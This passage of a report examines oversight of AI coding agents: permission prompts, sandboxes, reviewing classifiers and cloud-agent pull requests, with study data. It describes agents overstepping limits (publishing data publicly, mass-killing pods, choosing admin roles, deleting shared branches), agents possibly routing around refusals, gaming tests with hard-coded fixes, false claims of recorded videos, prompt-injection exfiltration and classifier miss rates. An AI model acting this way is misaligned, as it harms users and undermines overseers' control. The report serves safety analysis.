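About 62 percent of respondents also said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56 percent would never grant root access, which gives full control of the machine. Claude Code users' settings show how such a limit can fail. An allow rule for Python lets the agent run a program that reads any file the user can read, including passwords, without a prompt that mentions sensitive data. The respondents and the Claude Code users are different groups, so the two sets of figures don't prove that anyone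 broke their own rule.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. A third interviewee said they often approve requests without much thought when they're rushing. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, since the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

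Users can't always tell what effect a refusal has. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask first, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. In most products, a refusal applies to one command, so users can't distinguish "don't run this" from "don't do this by any means". Salerno and colleagues want tools to offer both answers.

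Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. The responses were self-reported. The sample came from professional contacts, social media and online communities, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

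### Rules written in advance

If people read individual requests badly, they might do better by deciding once what to allow, before the work starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were part of the job. The other seven were overreach, things nobody had asked the assistant to do, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

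One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask about | Own rules |
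|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they were 20 percentage points behind the group that decided every action and 14.5 points behind the group with the model, although the second difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still went to the same kind of prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

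Every action in the private information category was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked all of them without hindering the job. Ten of the 35 participants did so, while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked those 23 whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't have known in advance that no legitimate request would come up, but it protected them only if they later said no.

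Yan can't say why this group approved more of what it saw. Its members saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules sent back, so the groups didn't review the same set of prompts. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

The group with the model also provides evidence on another popular idea, that people pay more attention when asked less often. Its members saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and those 10 included all seven overreach actions, but they blocked no more overreach than the people who decided everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day. It is still evidence against the idea that fewer prompts alone will make people careful.

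Yan's participants blocked 60 percent of overreach when they decided every action, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, such as spending $12 on travel insurance, and might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

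Yan's simulation involved no real money or data, and its results may not carry over to developers with years of practice. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including the group that let the most overreach through.

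## Sandboxes and reviewing models in place of the person's approval

Sandboxes and reviewing models have now replaced most permission prompts. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so most commands can run without review. A reviewing model approves or denies most requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but the reviewing model denied only seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and prompted the user after the other three.

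### What a sandbox confines

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits hold even if the agent's model doesn't follow its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to every program a command starts, including whatever script `npm test` runs.

Sandboxes restrict file and network access, as Codex's default local settings do. Claude Code has a similar sandbox that users can switch on. It blocks changes outside the working folder and sends internet traffic through a proxy, a separate program that allows only approved sites and asks the user about new ones. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), each restriction depends on the other. An agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and an agent that could edit any file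 could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Actions inside the sandbox need no approval because the user has already accepted what those actions can affect. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this as setting limits up front instead of asking about each command. In an example from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes, credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.

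But the sandbox protects only what is outside it. A sandboxed command can still delete a day's unsaved changes to the project, and Codex runs such a command without first sending it to the user or the reviewing model for approval.

### Why a sandbox takes upkeep

Ordinary programming often needs access that a sandbox blocks. Installing a package requires the internet, and a single change may involve two repositories. Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

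Users may have to set up the sandbox before they start the agent. OpenAI tells Linux users to install bubblewrap, and on Ubuntu 24.04 they may also need administrator rights to load an extra security profile. They then have to decide which other folders the agent may change and which commands may run outside the sandbox.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some of the company's own settings, which make a general development folder writable, allow connections to OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login service, and block the text-sharing site pastebin.com. Unfamiliar sites require approval. Other rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect servers without asking. The company also logs how often the network limits block or interrupt Codex, to find settings that need adjusting.

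Each exception widens the sandbox's boundary so that the agent asks for approval less often. If the whole development folder is writable, an agent fixing one project can change every other project stored there. OpenAI recommends narrow exceptions, such as allowing `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, instead of every `python` command. But narrow rules need more maintenance because each new tool may require another rule.

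A reviewing model can handle a request that nobody wrote a rule for. It needs some setup too, because it can't otherwise identify which outside services belong to the company. In *Configure auto mode*, Anthropic tells organizations to list the repositories, storage locations and domains they trust.

### One request through Codex Auto-review

Suppose Codex is fixing the online shop's invoice bug and needs a package that isn't installed. It tries `npm install`, but the sandbox blocks the network connection. Codex then asks for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user would see a prompt, but with Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run.

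The reviewing agent receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, and relevant commands and their output, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, it can look up missing context with read-only checks but rarely does. It considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effects. If it approves, the command runs and the main agent continues. The approval doesn't open the network for later requests.

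Suppose the agent tries to upload real customers' invoices to an outside website to compare the rounding. Auto-review's policy is meant to block private data from going to untrusted destinations. After a denial, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. It could make up test invoices instead, or stop and ask the user.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewing agent also checks the retry, and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

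Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent because the main one is optimized to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

### One request through Claude Code auto mode

Auto mode works without a sandbox, so its reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, has to review many ordinary commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends allow rules that would let arbitrary code run, including the broad Python rules many users had written, because commands covered by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier.

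In one example from Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block when in doubt. Only flagged actions get a second, slower check, in which the model reasons before answering. Anthropic says auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent would then look for a safer approach, perhaps listing the branches and asking the user which to delete. In most sessions, the agent now receives only the message "Blocked by classifier", so it may have to work out the reason itself.

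When an action is blocked, the user gets a notification and can retry it with manual approval. Three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session bring back the permission prompts, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode on again. An allowed action resets only the consecutive count. In an unattended run that can't show prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

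The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything Claude Code must never do.

### What each reviewing model examines

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some calls to outside tools | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project |
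| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Agent's visible messages | Included | Removed |
| Output of earlier commands | Relevant parts included | Removed |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Not included | Not included |
| Response to repeated denials | Ends the turn | Returns to permission prompts |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic also hides command output because prompt injections, which are instructions planted in files or web pages to hijack an agent, usually enter there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that users hadn't authorized. A version given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had clearly requested.

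Without the output, the classifier can't tell whether an agent asking to cancel job "abc123" looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has added some facts back for particular cases. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. OpenAI's reviewing agent starts with more of the facts, but also with more text that could mislead it.

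Both models judge a command before it runs, so they have to predict its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which should remove old build files and rebuild the program. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only the build files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Claude Code's classifier can consider a script the agent wrote during the session, but it doesn't see the contents of existing files the agent has read. Codex's reviewing agent could open the file, but it doesn't review the command if the command can run inside the sandbox.

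Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have touched. They paired each task with a harmless one that used the same request and command. Six existing systems allowed the damage in 35 to 94 percent of the dangerous tasks. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a restricted environment that it can roll back, then shows a reviewing model what happened. Caper allowed the damage in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1 percent of the harmless ones.

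Wu, Chen and colleagues designed both the test and the system that scored best on it. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product as customers get it. Caper can only undo changes inside its own environment, so it blocks outgoing network connections. An agent that has to change a live database would still need approval based on a prediction.

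### How often they interrupt and how often they miss

In OpenAI's internal use, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The sandbox was on in both cases, so the reduction came from replacing the person who approved requests at its boundary. The 10,000-action illustration gives a similar ratio, with three stops instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues caution that such ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings. A company that has configured its sandbox well may see fewer difficult requests than a new user.

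| System | What the company tested | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI, March 2026 | Not published | Approved 99.1% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Not published | Missed 9.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
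| Claude Code auto mode | Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

Auto-review's 99.1 percent approval rate measures convenience more than safety. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure shows how rarely the model blocks what people accept. If those users approved requests without reading them, the model's agreement with them is weak evidence that the actions were safe.

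Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 real mistakes, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" didn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server.

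Anthropic published these results on 25 March 2026 and has since moved the classifier to a newer model. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Outside testers also found attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic used those attacks to strengthen it, but some attacks still succeeded in later tests.

Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long session. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the sessions a team at the software company Gusto analyzed included a block. She calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions would have about a 10 percent chance of blocking at least one in a session of 26 harmless actions. Gusto's figure therefore shows that blocks are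 fairly rare there, but it doesn't show whether they were correct.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing permission prompts may explain only part of this increase, because auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions. An agent that has misunderstood the task can therefore spend longer on the wrong solution.

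The figure of 25 percent more pull requests among people who chose auto mode is subject to self-selection, and it also doesn't measure the size or quality of those pull requests.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct comparison of harm in real use covers May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Its researchers used sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

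Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, so the result doesn't depend on its threshold for serious harm.

These percentages are rates of harm among the sessions that the safety systems flagged, not among all sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode had the same number of sessions, and ten in each mode caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.5 percent even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

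Users also chose their mode, and those working on a live database had good reason to keep manual approval, especially since Anthropic recommended it for such work. A mistake there could easily reach severity 7, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. However, auto mode sessions may have been longer, with more opportunities for something to go wrong, which would bias the comparison the other way.

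The grading adds another uncertainty, because the grader had to decide whether the user had asked for an action, and that was the question the classifier most often got wrong in March. If both models make the same mistake, an action that auto mode wrongly allowed could also be graded as requested. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgments.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had a stake in the results, since each was testing a product it wanted customers to adopt. A trial that assigned developers to modes at random and had outsiders grade all their sessions would remove most of these problems, but none of the usage figures comes from one.

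### What auto mode stopped, and what Anthropic leaves to people

Anthropic describes three incidents in which auto mode stopped its own employees' agents. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

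The incidents show why a sandbox can't always replace a reviewing model. A list of approved websites could have stopped the first agent from publishing the report. However, the billing role and the administrator role may both come from the same cloud service, so a sandbox that allows connections to that service would allow either role, regardless of which one the user wanted. The classifier could compare the role with the request. But Anthropic selected these three successes and doesn't list the dangerous actions that auto mode allowed over the same period.

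Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance of a failure from the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents get more access. A miss rate that is tolerable for a test database may be far too high for a database of customers' orders, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand.

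Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article already do this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each command by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests, so that he can read each review before it goes out.

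## How a cloud agent turns a task into a pull request

A cloud agent works without permission prompts, so its limits have to come from the machine it runs on and the branch it can write to. For example, these limits would apply if the online shop's developer gave the invoice bug to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

### From issue to draft pull request

The developer writes an issue describing the bug and picks Copilot from the list of assignees. Copilot receives the issue's title and description, the comments so far and any extra instructions. GitHub warns that Copilot won't see comments added to the issue after it's assigned. If a colleague comments ten minutes later that refunds have the same problem, someone has to repeat that in the pull request.

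The issue therefore needs to be complete at the start. GitHub's *Application card* recommends a clear description, full acceptance criteria and hints about which files to change. For the invoice bug, the issue could include one order with a wrong total, the correct total and the name of the file that calculates discounts.

Copilot reacts to the issue with an eyes emoji and soon opens a linked draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. It then works on a temporary machine, usually run by GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. It reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and pushes commits to the draft. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session can change only one repository and stops after 59 minutes, so a user has to split up a longer job.

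Before it finishes, Copilot scans its code for security flaws and leaked passwords, checks new packages for known vulnerabilities, and has Copilot code review, a separate AI reviewer, review the changes. It tries to fix any problems these checks find. Then it updates the pull request's description and requests a review from the developer, who gets a notification.

If the developer wants a change, they mention `@copilot` in a comment. This starts a new session, which has the context of the earlier ones and adds commits to the same branch. GitHub advises submitting review comments as a batch instead of one by one.

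Developers can also start a task from a chat message, Slack or GitHub's agents page. On the agents page, Copilot works on a branch and opens a pull request only if the user asks for one, so the user can revise the work first.

### How the other cloud agents differ

Codex splits the run into two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run first with full internet access so they can install packages, and then the agent runs with internet access off by default. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that the phases use separate terminal sessions, so a variable set by a setup script doesn't automatically reach the agent.

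When a developer starts a Claude Code cloud session from the terminal, the remote machine copies the code from GitHub, not from the developer's laptop. Anthropic tells users to push local commits first so that the agent doesn't work on outdated code. Claude Code then pushes a branch and normally leaves the user to create the pull request.

Cursor gives each agent a remote machine with a full desktop, where it can start the shop's website, open it in a browser and click through an order. On team accounts, the agent also tries to fix failing automated checks, up to ten times per pull request, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*. It stops once a person pushes a commit to the branch or sends it another message. After several repairs, a reviewer should check whether the agent fixed the code or changed the test.

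Devin shows the user a plan to revise before any of this begins.

### Safeguards around the branch

GitHub's documentation gives these defaults for the Copilot cloud agent.

| | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Where it can push | One branch, either a new one whose name starts with `copilot/` or that of the pull request where someone mentioned it | It can't push directly to the default branch |
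| Network | GitHub's own hosts and an allowlist, mostly of package sources | Administrators can add sites or turn the firewall off |
| Who may approve | The requester's approval doesn't count toward a required number | No effect where the project requires no approvals |
| The project's automated checks | Wait until someone with write access allows them | Administrators can let them run at once |

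The branch rule protects the main version of the code, but not a colleague's unfinished work. When someone with write access mentions `@copilot` on a colleague's pull request, by default Copilot pushes its commits directly to the colleague's branch.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot warns the reviewer in the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The reviewer can then see attempts that don't appear in the diff. But the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around it.

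OpenAI illustrates the danger with an issue that tells the agent to run a script, supposedly to reproduce a bug. The script sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. With internet access off, the upload fails. A user who needs internet access can limit the agent to requests that normally fetch data, which would also block this upload.

The approval rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* helps only where a project requires approvals. In other projects, the developer who assigned the task can merge the result without anyone else reading it. Administrators can also let an AI reviewer supply a required approval, though this option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

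Copilot can run tests on its own machine without permission. The project's automated workflows are riskier to run, because changes to a workflow file, or to a test it runs, might expose the project's secrets. So GitHub tells reviewers to inspect the changes, especially those to workflow files, before they click "Approve and run workflows".

Until someone approves the Actions workflows, the only test results are those from the agent's own machine. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators remove the approval requirement, and its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives slow test feedback as the reason. Without the requirement, unreviewed code may be able to access the project's secrets or change the repository.

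### What the reviewer receives

The pull request shows the reviewer the diff, the commits and a description, plus the results of the project's checks once they have run. The agent writes the description, so the reviewer has to compare it with the diff. Each commit message links to the session log. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. Anyone with access to the repository can normally read it.

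In one respect, this record is better than what a local session leaves. GitHub argues that decisions made while working with an assistant in an editor are lost unless somebody commits them. Here, a reviewer who wonders why Copilot wrote a new rounding function can follow the link and look for the reason, though that takes time and most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never did this.

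The developer also can't use the log to change the run if they open it only afterwards. If they watched the invoice fix live, they could see Copilot start on the new function and tell it to use the existing one, which Copilot would do after its current tool call. If they first notice the problem in the pull request, they have to ask for a rewrite and then read the change again, including any tests the agent built around the wrong function. Users can't steer Claude or Codex during a run when it works inside GitHub as a third-party agent.

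A developer who watches also picks up knowledge that a diff doesn't contain, such as which fixes the agent tried and abandoned.

Cursor adds screenshots, videos and log references, so a reviewer can see the corrected invoice without downloading the branch. But the agent chooses what to record, so the reviewer can learn more by taking over the remote desktop and trying a case the agent may have skipped, such as an order with two discounts.

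In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reported that agents sometimes said they had recorded a video that never appeared, and sometimes posted broken links. Teams can choose to embed recordings in GitHub, but anyone with the long web address can then open them without logging in, which matters if a video shows private information such as a customer's invoice.

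### A working program can have bad code

Suppose the issue mentions an order with a 15 percent discount, and the agent adds a line that subtracts one cent whenever the discount is 15 percent. The video shows the right total, and a test for that order passes. Invoices with a 12 percent discount are still wrong. Anyone who reads the new line would probably see that it doesn't fix the underlying error, but someone who only watched the video would have no reason to suspect that.

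More tests may not catch this mistake, because the agent often writes the tests too. If it has misunderstood the rounding rule, its tests may check for the same wrong totals. GitHub now lets projects block a merge when test coverage falls below a chosen level, but coverage measures how much of the code runs during the tests, so a test with the wrong expected answer still counts toward it.

Tests and videos also show only what a program does, so even better testing can't reveal a difference between two versions that do the same thing. For example, a reviewer has to read the code to see whether an invoice fix reuses the shop's rounding function or duplicates it.

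Cursor's February 2026 announcement, *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, calls the resulting pull requests "merge-ready". A video can support the claim that a feature works and save the reviewer from reading a change that plainly doesn't work, but it isn't evidence that the code is secure or easy to maintain.

### Several branches, one reviewer

Each cloud agent has its own machine, so a developer can start several at once without slowing down their laptop. The reviewer still reads one change at a time. As an illustration, suppose a developer assigns six tasks at 9:00, each takes an agent 40 minutes, each finished branch takes one person 20 minutes to review, and every branch passes on the first reading.

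| How the six tasks run | Last review ends |
|---|---|
| One after another, each reviewed before the next starts | 15:00 |
| All at once | 11:40 |
| All at once, with agents twice as fast | 11:20 |
| All at once, with reviews twice as fast | 10:40 |

Running the agents in parallel saves more than three hours. Review then takes up most of the remaining time, so doubling the reviewer's speed saves an hour, compared with 20 minutes for doubling the agents' speed. All six branches arrive at 9:40, but the reviewer doesn't open the last one until 11:20.

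If the developer starts six tasks an hour and the reviewer finishes three, the backlog grows by three an hour and reaches 24 after eight hours. The team then has to start fewer tasks, find more reviewers or read each change less closely.

If a project requires one human approval, GitHub's rules don't let the developer who launched the six agents provide it, so a colleague has to spend the two hours reviewing. If the developer also reads each change first, as they probably should, the six tasks take four hours of human review.

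When a reviewer requests changes, the pull request returns to the review queue. The agent may respond within a few minutes, but by then the reviewer is reading another branch and has to recall the first. GitHub's tools for managing this work include a desktop app that shows active sessions and open pull requests in one place, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*. The app can help a reviewer decide what to read next, but someone still has to read each diff.

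Parallel branches can also conflict when they are merged. Cursor tells users that separate machines let them run many agents without worrying about Git conflicts, but that is true only while the agents work. All six branches start from the same version of the shop, so once the first one merges, the other five are out of date. If two branches changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict. Copilot can resolve it, and GitHub says Copilot then reruns the build and tests and asks the developer to review the result, which puts the branch back in the review queue.

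Git doesn't detect every collision. Two agents might each write a rounding function, in different files and with different rules for half a cent. Git can merge both branches without a conflict. Each diff contains only one of the functions, so the reviewer has to remember the first branch while reading the second to notice that the shop now rounds in two ways.

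## How much work developers hand over, according to usage logs

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor published usage counts for their coding agents, such as how long an agent runs, how often users stop it and how many agents one person has working at once. In their data, half of all requests to Claude Code keep the agent busy for about 45 seconds or less, and most Codex users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time. A much smaller group runs several agents for hours. The logs don't show how carefully anyone read the results.

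### How long an agent works on one request

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in interactive Claude Code sessions from late September 2025 to early 2026. A turn starts when Claude begins working on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. A developer who sent 50 messages a day and got a typical mix of turns would see a turn of more than 45 minutes about once every 20 working days.

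The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and suggests that heavy users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks. After mid-January, the longest turns fell to about 42 minutes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

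Growth in the user base also makes the stable median hard to interpret. Existing users may have been handing over longer tasks while new users sent short ones, keeping the median unchanged. Turn length is an imperfect measure of work, since a faster model does the same job in less time.

Short requests are also common with agents other than Claude Code. Zed, a code editor, lets people use agents from several companies. Its *Agent Metrics* gives median response times of roughly 37 to 80 seconds, depending on the agent or model, and 90th percentiles of about 4 to 10 minutes.

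### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic also compared new and experienced users, including only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

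The two increases can occur together because a user who reviews each action before it runs has less need to interrupt. Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong file while fixing the online shop's invoices. A new user sees a permission prompt and refuses the edit. An experienced user who has turned off the prompts sees the edit happen and has to interrupt Claude by pressing Escape.

Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. An interruption does suggest that the user was paying attention at that moment, but experienced users left about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. For those turns, the logs don't show whether the user watched and was satisfied or was doing something else. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they rarely watched in real time.

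The reasons for interrupting also matter. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

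If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3 percent of turns. Some of those corrections may have stopped a harmful command, but none of the common reasons for interrupting is specifically about danger. Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work.

The comparison also overstates how much any one person changes. Someone who joined after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included, so the figures at 750 sessions cover only very heavy users, while those for new users cover everyone. People who like automation may use Claude Code more. Anthropic adds that some users probably just changed a default they didn't want, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

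These figures predate auto mode, so full automatic approval meant that actions ran without approval from a person or a reviewing model. Beginners who start in auto mode today never see most of the approval prompts that earlier users had to turn off.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude can also stop to ask for clarification. In 500,000 interactive sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

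Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and to obtain missing credentials or access in 12 percent. Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval before taking an action. Claude's questions therefore often involve design choices that do not appear in permission prompts.

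But an agent can only ask about a choice it notices. If Claude doesn't know that the shop already has a rounding function, it has no reason to ask whether to reuse it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode affect the count. Auto mode discourages questions, so Claude may now stop less often than it did in these sessions.

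Anthropic also found that, among companies building their own agents on its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

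The sample contained 998,481 calls made through Anthropic's API, only about half of which involved software engineering. Of all the calls, 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

### Who decides what

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. The study separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

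On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. This fits with Claude Code users rejecting far more plans than permission prompts. But a decision about what code to write can also shape the design. For example, writing a second rounding function would probably count as execution under Anthropic's definitions, and people mostly leave execution to the agent.

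A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per user message on average, sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per message when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time. The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must follow. In typical novice sessions, each message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

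Much of that gap disappeared when Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model. After those adjustments, each step up the scale came with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40 percent more actions and 60 percent more output.

Experts also succeeded more often. The study counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Fifteen percent of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions rated intermediate or higher. The link may be partly circular, because a session that goes badly can make the user look less expert. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

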